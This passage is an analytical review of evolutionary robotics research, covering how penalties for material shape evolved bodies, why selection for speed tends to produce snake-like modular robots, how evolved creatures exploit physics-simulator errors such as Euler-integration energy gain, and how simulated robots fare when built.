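Whether using material carries a penalty matters more when researchers use evolved robots to draw conclusions about animals. *Convergent evolution in silico reveals shape and dynamic principles of directed locomotion*, published in eLife with its reviews, examines whether an animal needs a symmetrical body with distinct parts to move well over the ground. Animals have only one evolutionary history, so the researchers evolved soft robots many times and looked for features the best ones shared.

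The robots occupied a space of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels, and every voxel was a muscle with its own timing. The researchers ran evolution 30 times each under Earth's gravity, Mars's gravity, and a very weak gravity that imitated buoyancy in water. Each run had 101 robots and lasted 1,500 generations. Each robot settled for two seconds, and its fitness was its average speed over the next 30 seconds. The researchers found that in shorter trials, robots that launched themselves quickly and then fell could beat steady walkers.

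In the revised paper, the researchers call average speed a proxy for "successful directed locomotion". The fitness function did not penalize the use of material or energy, and the researchers say they chose not to control energy consumption. They concluded that the fastest robots had a small to intermediate number of parts, few connections between them, and highly symmetrical shapes. The same pattern appeared in larger spaces and with a direct encoding.

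The paper's measures would not always detect box-like bodies, which it does not discuss. It defines a module as a group of touching voxels that swell at nearly the same time, and it compares modules to an animal's trunk and limbs. By this definition, a solid cube divided into eight smaller cubes, each with its own timing, has eight modules with three neighbours each. Both numbers fall within the range found among the study's fastest robots, yet the cube has no limbs.

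Bulk can also raise the symmetry score. The study mirrored each robot along two horizontal axes and measured the share of voxels that landed on another voxel. If voxels fill 70 per cent of the space at random, about 70 per cent of them will land on another voxel, and a full cube scores 100 per cent. So if faster robots also tended to be fuller, they would score higher on symmetry for that reason alone.

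Another of the study's results suggests that the fastest robots were not usually full cubes. A full cube is symmetrical along both axes, and only a small portion of the fastest robots were. Most often they were perfectly symmetrical along only one axis, as most animals are. Such a robot could still be a cube with a few voxels missing, but it would not fill the whole space available to it.

The reviewers of *Convergent evolution in silico reveals shape and dynamic principles of directed locomotion* objected to average speed as a measure of the ability to move. One pointed out that speed is not the same as efficiency, and that the study had not measured energy, work or power. The other called the link between average speed and the ability to move "tenuous", because stability and energy use matter too. In reply, the researchers added the word "proxy" and narrowed several claims to average speed.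 They defended their choice by arguing that predators and prey both depend on speed to survive, and left energy efficiency to future work.

The first reviewer wrote that the researchers still needed either a second measure or much narrower conclusions. That objection seems right, because the revised paper still describes bilateral symmetry as a law-like pattern for efficient locomotion, although no robot in the study gained anything by being efficient. An animal has to find food for every gram of muscle it grows and moves. The study supports a claim about which bodies are fast when there is no penalty for using more muscle, but it doesn't show whether the same shapes would win if there were one.

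### Other ways to charge for size

Researchers have charged for size in several ways, and the formula can matter as much as the decision to charge. Take three invented robots:

| Fitness function | 100 voxels, travels 6 | 400 voxels, travels 20 | 900 voxels, travels 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 6 | 20 | **30** |
| Distance × (1 − voxels/1,000) | 5.4 | **12** | 3 |
| Distance per 100 voxels | **6** | 5 | 3.3 |

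Cheney's formula favours the middle robot, while dividing distance by size favours the smallest. Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues (2017) divided distance by volume in *A Minimal Developmental Model Can Increase Evolvability in Soft Robots*. Their robots always had 48 voxels, but evolution could change the size of each voxel. A robot with a volume of 48 that moved 48 units scored 1, and so did a similar robot with a volume of 12 that moved 12 units.

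Dividing distance by volume penalizes large bodies heavily. If a robot doubles in every dimension and still covers the same number of its own body lengths, it travels twice as far with eight times the volume, so its score falls to a quarter. A safeguard in the simulation helps keep the robots from shrinking to nothing. Voxels smaller than the normal size swell less, and a voxel at the minimum size does not swell at all. If distance depended only on how far the sides of the voxels move, a robot made of identical voxels would, by a rough calculation, score best with sides three-eighths of the normal length.

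Because the muscles change a robot's volume throughout the trial, the program worked out the score in steps of a hundredth of a second. If y is the robot's position and Q its volume,

F = Σ [y(t) − y(t−1)] / {[Q(t) + Q(t−1)] / 2}.

A robot could increase this sum without getting anywhere. If it rocked forward by one unit while its volume was 40, and back by one unit while its volume was 60, it would gain 1/40 − 1/60 in every cycle. Kriegman and colleagues report no robot that did this. They did give a score of zero to any robot that rolled onto its top, because a rolling ball would otherwise have dominated.

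They ran no comparison without the division, so its effect on the size of their robots is unknown. A follow-up, *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017), instead measured distance in body lengths, with the body length fixed at four voxels for every robot. Dividing all the distances by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, so this measure did not penalize larger robots.

Corucci and colleagues' algorithm treated distance, the number of voxels and the percentage of voxels that were muscle as three separate objectives, so they did not have to choose a formula to combine them. One robot beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If distance and voxel count were the only objectives, none of the three robots in the table would beat another, because each larger robot travels further. The designer can then compare the unbeaten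 robots and decide how much extra material to accept for extra distance.

A robot can also improve its score on the muscle objective by adding passive material, which lowers its percentage of muscle without saving any energy. For example, a robot with 100 muscle voxels out of 200 is 50 per cent muscle, and adding 200 passive voxels brings that down to 25 per cent. The objective that counts voxels penalises the larger robot but does not rule it out, because it still scores better on the muscle objective. Corucci and colleagues noticed this danger in their softest land robots, which collapsed under their own weight and scored only by sprawling across the ground. They warn that evolution might add passive material to such robots, and that a reader could mistake the low percentage of muscle for an efficient gait.

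*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) raises a related problem with Cheney's robots, which rarely used the stiff, bone-like material. A designer could reward bone in the fitness function, but evolution might then use too much of it, and nobody knows beforehand how much to encourage. The paper instead looks for the best robot at each level of bone use. A designer who is unsure how heavily to penalize material could do the same with the number of voxels.

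A charge for material does not guarantee a lean body either. Collins, Geles and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the Targeted Environment-Specific Evolution of Robot Components*, evolved the lower legs of a six-legged robot and left the rest of the robot and its controller alone. They built each leg from curves in a grid of 8,192 voxels, and looked for the leg with the lowest value of

f = (τ / n) × (1 + δ / 5),

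where τ is the total torque the leg's motors needed for one stride, n is the number of time steps and δ is the percentage of the grid that the leg filled.

The best legs for soil had 425 voxels on average, while the best legs for loose gravel had 2,071. Collins and colleagues think that a larger foot kept the leg from sinking into the gravel, where dragging it out would have taken more torque. On soil the leg could not sink, so the penalty for material had more influence. As written, the formula roughly doubles the torque score of an average soil leg and multiplies that of an average gravel leg by six. However, the paper does not make clear whether the program stored the percentage as a fraction, in which case the penalty would add only about 5 per cent to the gravel leg's score.

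Some of the soil legs still had pieces that seemed to do nothing. Collins and colleagues noticed that these were often the ends of curves whose other parts strengthened the leg or improved its grip. Mutation could not easily remove the useless end without disturbing the useful part, so the end survived even though it made the score worse. They did not evolve any legs without the penalty for material, so it is unclear how much material the penalty saved.

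## Why does selection for speed alone often produce snakes?

Penalizing material mainly changes the size of a robot's body. In robots built from rigid modules, selecting only for speed also tends to produce a particular shape, a long chain of parts that researchers call a snake.

Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and their collaborators, who share a simulator called Revolve. Its robots are built from a core, bricks and motorised hinge joints. The core carries the controller board and serves as the head. Modules can attach to any of the four sides of the core or a brick, but only to the two ends of a joint.

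### Selecting for speed, novelty and limbs

In *Effects of Selection Preferences on Evolved Robot Morphologies and Behaviors*, Miras, Haasdijk and colleagues (2018) evolved modular robots under fitness functions that rewarded novelty, speed, the number of limbs, or combinations of the three. A novelty score depends on how much a robot's body differs from the others, regardless of how well it moves, so selecting for novelty alone shows which bodies mutation and crossover tend to produce when speed doesn't matter.

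*Environmental influences on evolvable robots* (Miras, Ferrante and Eiben, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which selection for novelty alone favoured bodies with one or two limbs, and most of the remaining modules lengthened those limbs. Selection for speed then produced the same I-shaped bodies. The researchers suspected that the encoding was responsible, so they rewarded diversity of shape along with speed, and also rewarded limbs explicitly. The populations became varied and many-limbed, but slower. The researchers concluded that the snakes were probably a better design for this task and that the encoding's bias alone could not explain them.

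Neither this account nor a later one, which calls the many-limbed robots "much slower", gives the speeds. Rewarding both speed and number of limbs would also lower the population's average speed, even if the best six-limbed robot could keep up with the best snake. This is because a slow robot with six limbs can be chosen as a parent over a faster one with four.

### How to measure a snake

Miras and colleagues describe bodies by numbers, so that they can compare whole populations. Size is the number of modules. Proportion is the shorter side of the body divided by the longer. For limbs, the program counts the modules attached by only one face, leaving out the core, and divides by the largest number of such ends that a body of that size could have. For a body of m modules, where m is at least 6, that maximum is

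2⌊(m − 6)/3⌋ + (m − 6) mod 3 + 4,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. Symmetry is the share of modules that have a partner on the other side of a line through the core. The table applies these measures to two invented robots with modules of equal size.

| Measure | Snake of 13 modules, core in the middle | Cross of 13 modules, four arms of three |
|---|---|---|
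| Proportion | 0.08 | 1 |
| Limbs | 2 of a possible 9, or 0.22 | 4 of a possible 9, or 0.44 |
| Symmetry | 1 | 1 |

Proportion distinguishes the two bodies best, while symmetry does not distinguish them. Moving the snake's core to one end would lower its symmetry from 1 to 0 without changing its outline.

The measure of joints can also mislead, because it counts a joint only if each end connects to a brick or the core. A snake made of a core and twelve joints in a row would score zero despite having twelve motors.

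### Flat ground and a slope

In their 2020 study, Miras and colleagues compared robots evolved on a flat floor with robots evolved on a floor tilted by 5 degrees. They did 20 runs on each surface, each with a population of 100 robots of at most 15 modules evolving for 100 generations. Fitness was speed in one direction (uphill on the slope) over 50 seconds.

On flat ground the robots became large and elongated, with many joints and few limbs, and most of them rolled. On the slope they were smaller and less elongated, with more limbs, and moved about a third as fast, rowing or dragging themselves along with their heads level. When every robot had to perform on both surfaces, the bodies resembled those from the slope, and the robots moved about half as fast on each surface as those evolved for that surface alone.

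The slope changed the bodies even though the score still measured only speed, with no penalty for length. No other environments the researchers tried had this effect. They say that in unpublished experiments, very different environments produced the same type of robot. Changing the terrain can therefore remove the snakes, but not every change does.

The score also needed a correction for the slope. A robot without joints cannot move, even downhill, so its score of zero would have beaten that of every robot that slipped backwards while climbing. Miras and colleagues gave motionless robots −0.1 and divided negative speeds by ten, so standing still scored the same as sliding back at 1 centimetre per second. A robot that crept uphill even very slightly still avoided the penalty. Early in the runs, the populations on the slope consisted of tiny robots that hardly moved, but larger climbers later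 replaced them.

### Why a chain suits these robots

The available modules probably explain part of the tendency toward snakes. A body can branch only at the core or at a brick, because a joint has just two ends. If more motors make a robot faster and the program caps the number of modules, each brick uses a slot that could have gone to a motorized joint. A body with no bricks can have at most four limbs, all growing from the core, and lengthening one limb leaves fewer joints for the others.

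Rolling is also easy to control. Suppose a chain's joints alternate between bending up and down and bending left and right. If the up-and-down joints all swing together and the left-and-right joints follow a quarter of a cycle later, the direction of the bend travels round the body and the chain rolls sideways like a log. The controller needs only two timings, however long the chain is. A walking robot, by contrast, usually needs to move its legs at different times, and it must not fall over between steps.

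Nobody has isolated either effect, but one experiment fits the idea that the chain of modules matters more than which modules are in it. *The Effects of the Environment and Linear Actuators on Robot Morphologies* (2022) added a linear actuator, a motor that pushes and pulls in a straight line, to the available modules. On a plain surface, this did not significantly change speed or any measure of body shape, and most of the robots were snakes with or without it. Replacing some of a snake's hinges with linear actuators did not change how it moved, so selection favored neither.

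Selection for speed can produce quite different bodies in other kinds of robot. In *Convergent evolution in silico reveals shape and dynamic principles of directed locomotion*, for example, it produced symmetrical soft robots, although a straight snake in the main experiments could be at most four voxels long.

### Do snakes survive when every robot can learn?

A many-limbed body may lose only because it inherited a bad controller. To test whether training removes the snakes, Luo, Zeeuwe and Eiben (2021), in *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system*, evolved robots with and without a learning period. Both versions used an L-system, the rule-rewriting encoding that Miras and colleagues also used, and measured fitness as speed over 30 seconds. In the version with learning, every new robot tried 250 controllers before the program compared it with the others.

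With learning, the average speed rose faster, and the robots became bigger and somewhat wider. But both versions evolved towards few limbs, most often a single long one. The first robots in each run had several limbs, so these populations did not simply keep their starting shape. The test was fairly short, however, at 30 generations, with only ten runs of each version.

Luo, Stuurman and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*. They used a CPPN encoding, limited bodies to ten modules and had the robots head for targets in three directions. The fitness function rewarded distance covered towards the target and penalised straying or taking a winding path. Without learning, the best robots were flat, had few limbs and consisted only of joints. With 100 learning trials for each target, the robots evolved more limbs, more bricks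 and greater symmetry.

The robots with learning also scored far higher. In one comparison, after both versions had used 30,000 tests, the best robot with learning scored 31.9 in the first generation, while the best without learning scored 1.92 after 199 generations. The joint-only robots travelled far but did not head for the targets. Luo and colleagues call them a local optimum, and the evidence supports that here, because the same encoding and fitness function produced much better robots with learning.

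Learning alone cannot explain the difference between the two studies, since snakes persisted in 2021 even with 250 learning trials per robot. The encoding and the task also differed, and the task may matter a great deal. The 2022 robots steered by slowing the joints on one side of the body. A straight chain pointing forwards has no joints on either side, so it cannot turn this way, but a robot with limbs on the left and right can. Running both encodings on both tasks would show how much each contributed.

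### What a battery changed

Rolling about with every motor running uses a lot of energy, and a fitness function based on speed ignores this. Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, gave each robot a simulated battery. At every step of the simulation, the program calculated the energy used as

ΔC = Σ max(0, M × Φ),

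where M is the torque at a joint, Φ is its angular speed, and the sum runs over all the joints. A joint that turned against its own torque counted as using nothing, and so did the controller board. Each battery started with a charge of 10. The largest robots used about 12 on average in a full trial, so a big, busy robot would run flat and its trial would end early.

In the baseline runs, robots were selected only for speed. In the others, speed and remaining charge were separate objectives, and the algorithm favoured robots that no other robot beat on both. Each kind of run was repeated ten times, with 100 robots evolving for 100 generations. The table describes the last generation, about 1,000 robots from each kind of run.

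| | Selected for speed | Selected for speed and charge |
|---|---|---|
| Robots faster than 7 cm/s | 91 | 9 |
| Average number of joints in those robots | 8.88 | 7.44 |
| Robots with nine joints | 940 | 71 |
| Average speed of those robots | 4.33 cm/s | 5.35 cm/s |

Under selection for speed alone, almost every robot ended up with nine joints, close to the limit of ten. When selection also favored remaining battery charge, robots of that size became rare. The median robot was considerably slower, partly because the algorithm kept robots that hardly moved. Some were made only of bricks and were useless for locomotion, but no robot could beat them on charge because they finished the trial with a full battery.

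The robots that did move were still mostly snakes, and the fastest in both sets tended to travel by rotating about their own axis. So snakes evolve even when energy use is penalized, at least in this system. The penalty made them shorter but did not lead to another kind of body.

Rebolledo and colleagues predicted that energy-aware evolution would yield smaller robots of the same speed, or faster robots of the same size. They found little support for the first prediction, because only nine energy-aware robots passed 7 centimetres per second. The number of joints did not differ significantly between these nine and the other fast robots, but a test with only nine robots in one group could easily miss a difference of one or two joints.

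Nine-joint robots were about 24 per cent faster when selection counted battery charge as well as speed. This may be because of which robots survived, rather than because saving energy makes a robot faster. With two objectives, a large robot that uses much of its battery survives only if it is fast, whereas in the baseline nearly all robots had nine joints, including the slow ones. Robots in the same run are also related, so 1,000 robots from ten runs provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent robots would.

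Rebolledo and colleagues suggest another reason is that efficient robots stayed in the simulation longer. If so, energy use also mattered somewhat in the baseline, because its robots soon evolved to use up their whole charge.

### Snakes with skeletons

Snakes also appeared in a system with entirely different parts. In *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots*, Li, Kong and Kriegman (2024) evolved soft robots with rigid bones and motorised joints inside them. A neural network turned 512 numbers into a body on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels, so the program could vary bones and flesh together by changing the numbers. Each generation had 64 designs, and reinforcement learning trained a single controller to drive them all. Fitness depended on how far a robot moved in ten seconds.

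On flat ground, the winning bodies were fast snakes with two joints, the fewest a body could have without a heavy penalty. Selection for speed also produced snakes in the Amsterdam baseline, but those had nearly the largest number of joints allowed. Li and colleagues think that two-jointed snakes won because they are easier to control, which makes sense when one controller has to learn to drive 64 different bodies at once.

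The researchers ran evolution for 100 generations to see whether legs would appear, but none did. They then changed the fitness function to favour robots that held themselves up. During learning, the program subtracted from the reward the proportion of the body within 5 centimetres of the ground. For selection, it divided the original fitness by the average of that proportion. Suppose a snake scores 9 for distance with 90 per cent of its body near the ground, and a legged robot scores 3 with 20 per cent near the ground. After the division, the snake scores 10 and the legged robot scores 15.

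The new score produced bodies with more joints, and the best robot walked on legs. Rougher terrain changed the bodies without any new term in the fitness function. On ground with potholes, the robots were longer and more complex than the snakes and often had broad feet, which they used to push against the walls of the holes. On a mountainside they were slightly more complex. These results show that such bodies can evolve, but two runs in each setting are too few to estimate reliably how often they do.

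Li and colleagues describe the snakes on flat ground as local optima. Showing this would require a legged robot that beats the snakes at the original task, but the legged robots won on a different measure, one that divided by ground contact. No legs evolved in a hundred generations, which is consistent with their description but equally consistent with snakes being the fastest bodies the system can produce.

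### When a cost for complexity makes a difference

If flat ground needs only a simple body, harder ground should produce more complicated bodies. Auerbach and Bongard (2012) tested this in *On the Relationship Between Environmental and Morphological Complexity in Evolved Robots*, using flat ground and 49 icy landscapes. The ice came in slippery blocks of different heights and spacings, and a robot could push itself forward only by reaching into the gaps. Each robot consisted of a CPPN-generated shape and its mirror image, joined by a short bar with two hinges. Evolution could therefore make a robot's surface more elaborate but could not add joints.

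Ordinary measures of distance would have rewarded bodies that fell forward. The researchers instead subtracted the position of the robot's foremost point at the start of the trial from the position of its rearmost point at the end. A pole that tips over on a fixed foot scores at most zero. The measure also penalizes length in the direction of travel. A robot 2 metres long that crawls 3 metres forwards scores 1, while one that is half a metre long and moves as far scores 2.5. A snake that rolls sideways would lose little, because its length lies across its path.

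This study did not penalize complexity, yet more complex robots tended to evolve on the ice. One sign was that their bodies usually filled less of the box surrounding them. On flat ground, the box averaged 3.58 times the robot's volume, and on most of the icy landscapes the ratio was significantly higher. But a thin sheet or a simple C-shape also leaves most of its box empty, so a high ratio does not prove that a body is complex.

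Two years later, *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines* (Auerbach and Bongard, 2014) measured a body's complexity by the entropy of its curvature. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where each p is the share of the surface that has a particular curvature. With logarithms to base 2, a surface with the same curvature everywhere scores 0, and one divided equally among eight curvatures scores 3. Repeating the same bump many times adds little. Among the best robots from 9,800 runs, entropy ranged from 0.66 to 3.84, and the bodies with high values looked more intricate.

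As the robots became better at moving, their complexity rose by more than chance would produce. In further runs, Auerbach and Bongard also selected for simplicity, so a more complex robot had to move better than a simpler one to be kept. In these runs, robots in the icy landscapes tended to be more complex than those on flat ground. They limit their conclusion about the environment to evolution that also selects for simplicity.

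A hypothetical example shows why a penalty on complexity matters. Suppose robots need a complexity of 1 to cross flat ground and 2.5 to cross ice, but random change and biases in the encoding bring every population to about 3. Without a penalty, both populations end at 3, and the terrain seems to have no effect. With one, selection removes complexity that does not help, and the populations settle near 1 and 2.5. If the ice required a complexity of 3.5, the difference would be visible even without a penalty.

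A penalty for complexity therefore reveals the environment's effect on evolved bodies when they would otherwise collect surplus structure that hides what each environment requires. The penalty is unnecessary when unsuitable bodies already perform badly in the environment, as long rolling robots did on the tilted floor. If the penalty is too large, it can hide the effect, because robots on both surfaces may become equally simple and equally bad at moving.

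However, harder tasks do not always require more complex bodies. In experiments where teams of robots worked together to gather objects, simpler bodies did about as well as complex ones.

### Does a snake game the measure?

A snake that rolls quickly across a flat floor satisfies the fitness function by moving, unlike a tower that falls over once and stops. In *animal like emergent robots*, a short summary of their 2018 experiments, Miras, Haasdijk and colleagues present the bodies and gaits as animal-like results that nobody had built into the system, and they plainly didn't regard them as cheating.

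Anyone who claims that the snake is a good body for speed needs to compare it with the best alternatives after every robot has had enough time to learn. The slower many-limbed robots of 2018 are some evidence for the claim, and the snakes that persisted in 2021 when robots could learn are better evidence. A stronger test would take finished many-limbed bodies, train their controllers for speed alone until they stopped improving, and race them against snakes trained in the same way. If the snakes still won, the result would hold for that set of modules and that floor.

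Another possibility is that snakes win because the search is too weak to find better bodies. Showing this would require finding a body that the same encoding can produce and that scores higher on the same measure. The 2022 experiment found one for robots that had to steer, but none of these studies has found one for plain speed on flat ground.

A search may get stuck on simple bodies. *Phenotypic complexity and evolvability in evolving robots* found that soft robots with more body parts had more room to improve through mutation, yet evolution remained stuck on simpler, inferior bodies. When more genes contribute to a body, a mutation is more likely to disturb it, so a complex robot's offspring more often do worse than their parent. Starting from a wide variety of bodies might help. In *Constrained by Design*, for example, populations evolved for novel shapes until generation 49 and then for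 speed.

Calling the snake specification gaming requires evidence that the designer wanted more than speed on a flat floor and that the snake fails to provide it. Suppose the designer wanted a robot that could cross varied ground or keep a camera level. Miras and colleagues report that robots evolved on flat ground mostly fell down the hill when placed on a slope, while robots evolved on the slope could still travel in the required direction on flat ground. Speed on flat ground is a poor proxy for that aim, and the problem lies as much in testing only on flat ground as in the fitness formula.

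Li and colleagues come closest to this position, because they wanted legs and changed the score when they got snakes. But their preference for legs doesn't by itself make the snakes a hack, since the original task didn't require a robot to stand up. As with the other recorded cases, whether this one should count as specification gaming depends on how clearly the designer's intention can be established apart from the score.

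## How do bodies evolve to exploit errors in the simulator?

Simulator exploits depend on an error in the physics program, and selection favours the bodies that trigger it. The snakes and Sims's falling towers, by contrast, moved by ordinary physics.

Evolution can find errors that a programmer would miss. If one random body in 10,000 triggers an error, a programmer who tests 50 bodies by hand will almost certainly not see it. A run that tests 30,000, about the most Sims tested in one run, has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one such body. If the error raises its score, that body has more offspring than its rivals, and further mutations can raise the false score further. Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator.

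### How a long time step creates energy

A physics program cannot follow motion continuously. It calculates the forces at one moment, treats them as constant for a short time step, moves everything accordingly and starts again. The simplest way to do this is Euler integration. If an object has position x, velocity v and acceleration a, a step of length h gives

new x = x + hv and new v = v + ha,

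where x, v and a are the values at the start of the step.

Suppose a 1-kilogram mass is attached to a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, so its acceleration is a = −100x, where x is its displacement from rest. Someone stretches the spring by 10 centimetres and lets go. Without friction, a real mass would swing 10 centimetres to either side of its rest position, never exceed 1 metre per second and keep its energy of 0.5 joules. The table shows the results of Euler integration with a time step of 0.1 seconds.

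| Time | Position | Velocity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.1 m | 0 m/s | 0.5 J |
| 0.1 s | 0.1 m | −1 m/s | 1 J |
| 0.2 s | 0 m | −2 m/s | 2 J |
| 0.3 s | −0.2 m | −2 m/s | 4 J |

In the first step, the program updates the mass's speed but moves it at its old speed, which was zero. The mass is now moving while the spring is still fully stretched, so the program has counted the same energy twice. After three steps, the mass has eight times the energy it started with and is further out than a real spring could carry it.

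If k is the spring's stiffness and m the mass, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + h²k/m.

Here that factor is 2. With a step of 0.01 seconds it is 1.01, and the energy grows by 35 per cent over the same 0.3 seconds. With a step of 0.001 seconds the energy grows by 3 per cent. Energy also grows faster when k/m is large, as it is for a stiff spring or a light mass, so a time step that works well for a heavy, slow body can fail badly for a small part that moves quickly.

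### Twitching swimmers and self-striking jumpers

Sims's simulator originally used Euler integration. According to Lehman and colleagues, this method handled typical motion well, but errors could build up in faster motion. Some of Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies rapidly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Small parts may have suited this exploit because, in the system Sims published, the larger of the two blocks at a joint set the joint's strength. Shrinking a small flap on a big block to a tenth of its length in every dimension would make it a thousand times lighter without weakening the joint, so the joint could shake it far more violently. The simulated water pushed back on a moving surface in proportion to its area and speed, so a flap that moved faster than its joint could really have driven it would get a bigger push.

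The published system replaced Euler integration with a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which samples the acceleration several times within each step, estimates the error and adjusts the length of the step. Even an ordinary fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which makes no such adjustment, is much more accurate than Euler integration for the spring in the table. With the same step of a tenth of a second, it loses about 1 per cent of the spring's energy at each step, whereas Euler integration doubles the energy.

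Sims's jumpers exploited a different bug, in the collision code. If a creature struck the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the program threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers. Sims measured jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. That measurement was accurate, but the launch was physically impossible. When two parts of one body push on each other, the forces cancel, so a real animal can raise its centre of mass only by pushing on something else, such as the ground.

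Once Sims had fixed these errors, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

### Soft robots that shrank to gain speed

The twitching swimmers needed only one small body part to exploit the simulator, but in the soft voxel robots of Cheney and colleagues, an error in the time step changed the size of the whole body.

To save computing time, the simulator estimated how long a time step each robot could tolerate. It treated robots with more voxels as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps, so robots with few voxels got long steps. During a long step, a robot's lowest voxels could pass from above the floor to well inside it before the program detected a collision. The program then corrected this impossible position by pushing the voxels upwards, which gave the robot energy that no muscle had supplied. The resulting vibrations moved the robot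 quickly across the ground.

The false energy a voxel gains when it hits the floor grows roughly with the square of the simulator's time step. Suppose the floor pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, and a voxel reaches it at speed v. In one time step of length h, the voxel sinks by hv, and the floor stores an energy of ½k(hv)² even though the voxel has not yet slowed down. If the step is ten times longer, the voxel sinks ten times deeper and gains a hundred times as much energy. An upward push alone cannot move a robot sideways, but a lopsided robot tilts as it bounces, and friction can turn its uneven landings into drift, much as a vibrating phone creeps across a table.

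A robot that lost some voxels therefore got a longer time step, a stronger push from the floor and a higher score. Its offspring could gain more by losing more voxels, and evolution reduced the bodies to a few voxels without any need for the fitness function to reward small size.

In the experiments that Cheney and colleagues published in 2013, by contrast, robots evolved without a penalty for voxels were larger. So body size cannot be attributed to the fitness function without checking the simulator too. A penalty for voxels would have pushed evolution further towards the vibrating robots that exploited the error. Under the formula Cheney and colleagues used, a robot of five voxels in a space of 1,000 keeps 99.5 per cent of its distance, and larger robots keep less.

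The researchers increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, which drained energy from the bounce, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step so that robots sank less far into the floor. Only the change to the time step deals with the cause. Extra damping also takes energy from robots that bounce by their own muscle power, and a minimum size excludes small robots that move without exploiting the error.

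Running a finished robot again with the time step halved tests for errors of this kind and takes little compute. A gait that doesn't rely on such errors should cover nearly the same distance. In the simple floor model described above, the false energy from each impact would fall to a quarter.

Strgar and colleagues built an automatic check into their evolution of flat spring robots. The program scored each robot after every round of training and discarded any whose score changed very sharply from one round to the next. The researchers had found that such jumps usually meant the body had become unstable, which could produce a large false displacement. The program also discarded robots with infinite or undefined scores. These checks removed an average of 0.2 per cent of the robots in each run, or about 20,000 out of ten million. That many robots with huge false scores could have filled the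 whole population of 10,000 twice. The check for sharp changes would still miss a robot that gained about the same false distance in every round.

Some simulator errors are deliberate. Strgar and colleagues considered a no-slip floor acceptable for flat ground, but they warn that on other surfaces it lets robots climb walls and cross ceilings like geckos. For rough terrain, they wrote a friction model that let the masses slide.

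### Overlapping legs and a hole in the ceiling

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's public list, includes two more creatures that exploited physics errors. One comes from a 2019 Code Bullet video about walkers in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics program. The walkers pushed one leg into the other, and the overlap produced phantom forces that slid them along the ground. The forces probably arose because the program was pushing the legs apart.

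The other comes from a 2015 video by Jesús Higueras, who wanted a creature that would stick to the ceiling for as long as possible. Its score was its average height during the run. The creature found a bug that snapped it out of bounds. The measure also contributed to the problem, because a creature above the ceiling scores higher than one clinging to it. If the score had been the time spent touching the ceiling, time out of bounds would have added nothing to it.

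Both entries are based on videos instead of papers, and neither makes clear whether the creature's body evolved or only its movements. They illustrate well how physics simulators fail, but they are weak evidence of how those failures affect the bodies that evolve.

### What happens when someone builds the robot

Even a simulator with no bugs leaves things out. Researchers call the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the real world the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes it as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical mechanism that the simulator does not reproduce accurately. A simulator exploit is therefore likely to fail when the robot is built, since a real floor will not throw a robot forward when the robot sinks into it. An exploit of the fitness function can still work, because one of Sims's towers would fall over in a laboratory too.

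*Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) cites an estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of studies in evolutionary robotics tested the resulting behaviour on real robots. The study tested learned controllers on three physical modular robots. All three basically moved in the intended directions, but had more difficulty than their simulated versions.

*Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots evolved to handle objects, with up to five limbs and 25 joints and no fixed plan for where the limbs should go. Reinforcement learning trained a controller for each body. The program turned each design into printable parts, rejected any body too small to hold its motors, and carved away material that would collide when a joint moved. This last step rules out bodies like the Box2D walkers, whose legs passed into each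 other.

| Task | In simulation | With the built robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate an object, two working limbs | 3.66 radians per second | 1.39 radians per second on average, over 15 new objects |
| Pick up an object and hold it | 99% success | 80% of 240 attempts, over 24 new objects |
| Pull a cube out of a narrow pipe | Success in every training episode | Equally successful |
| Hang from a bar with a 500-gram load | Held on throughout in 99.9% of training episodes | Gripped the bar and hung from it |

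The real two-limbed robot kept only 38 per cent of its simulated speed, turning objects 13 times a minute instead of about 35. Some of this loss may come from the real objects, which had not been part of its training. The tests of picking up objects also differed. In the simulated test used to select bodies, a force pulled on the object for a minute, while the real robot only had to lift the object and keep hold of it. It failed completely with only one object, a 687-gram salt container, and was least reliable with round ones.

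Although the speeds fell on real objects, the designs ranked in the same order as in simulation. The two-limbed robot was fastest, followed by an earlier optimised hand by Fay and colleagues, and then a hand modelled on a human one. But a high score in simulation did not guarantee a generally useful body. Another of the fittest evolved robots, with four working limbs, rotated five cubes at a good speed and could also turn an orange, but it failed with the other nine objects.

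Guo and colleagues prepared the winning robots for physical use after evolution had finished. During evolution, each controller received the object's exact position, which the physical robot could not sense. The researchers then trained a new controller that used only the joint positions and previous commands, and refined it in simulations with randomly varied physical properties. This can make a controller less dependent on the details of one simulator, but the bodies had already evolved under fixed physics.

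Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, introduced the variation earlier. They searched for ways to connect up to five identical modules, each with two rigid links and a motorised joint. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new design using a statistical model of earlier results. While training a controller for every candidate body, they randomly varied the simulated masses, friction, link lengths and joint damping. They also imitated delays in the wireless connection by making the robot repeat its previous command half the time. A body that worked only under one exact set of conditions would have scored poorly in simulation, before anyone built it.

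Their reward also left little to gain from impossible speed. The main term was

exp(−(0.6 − v)² / 0.15),

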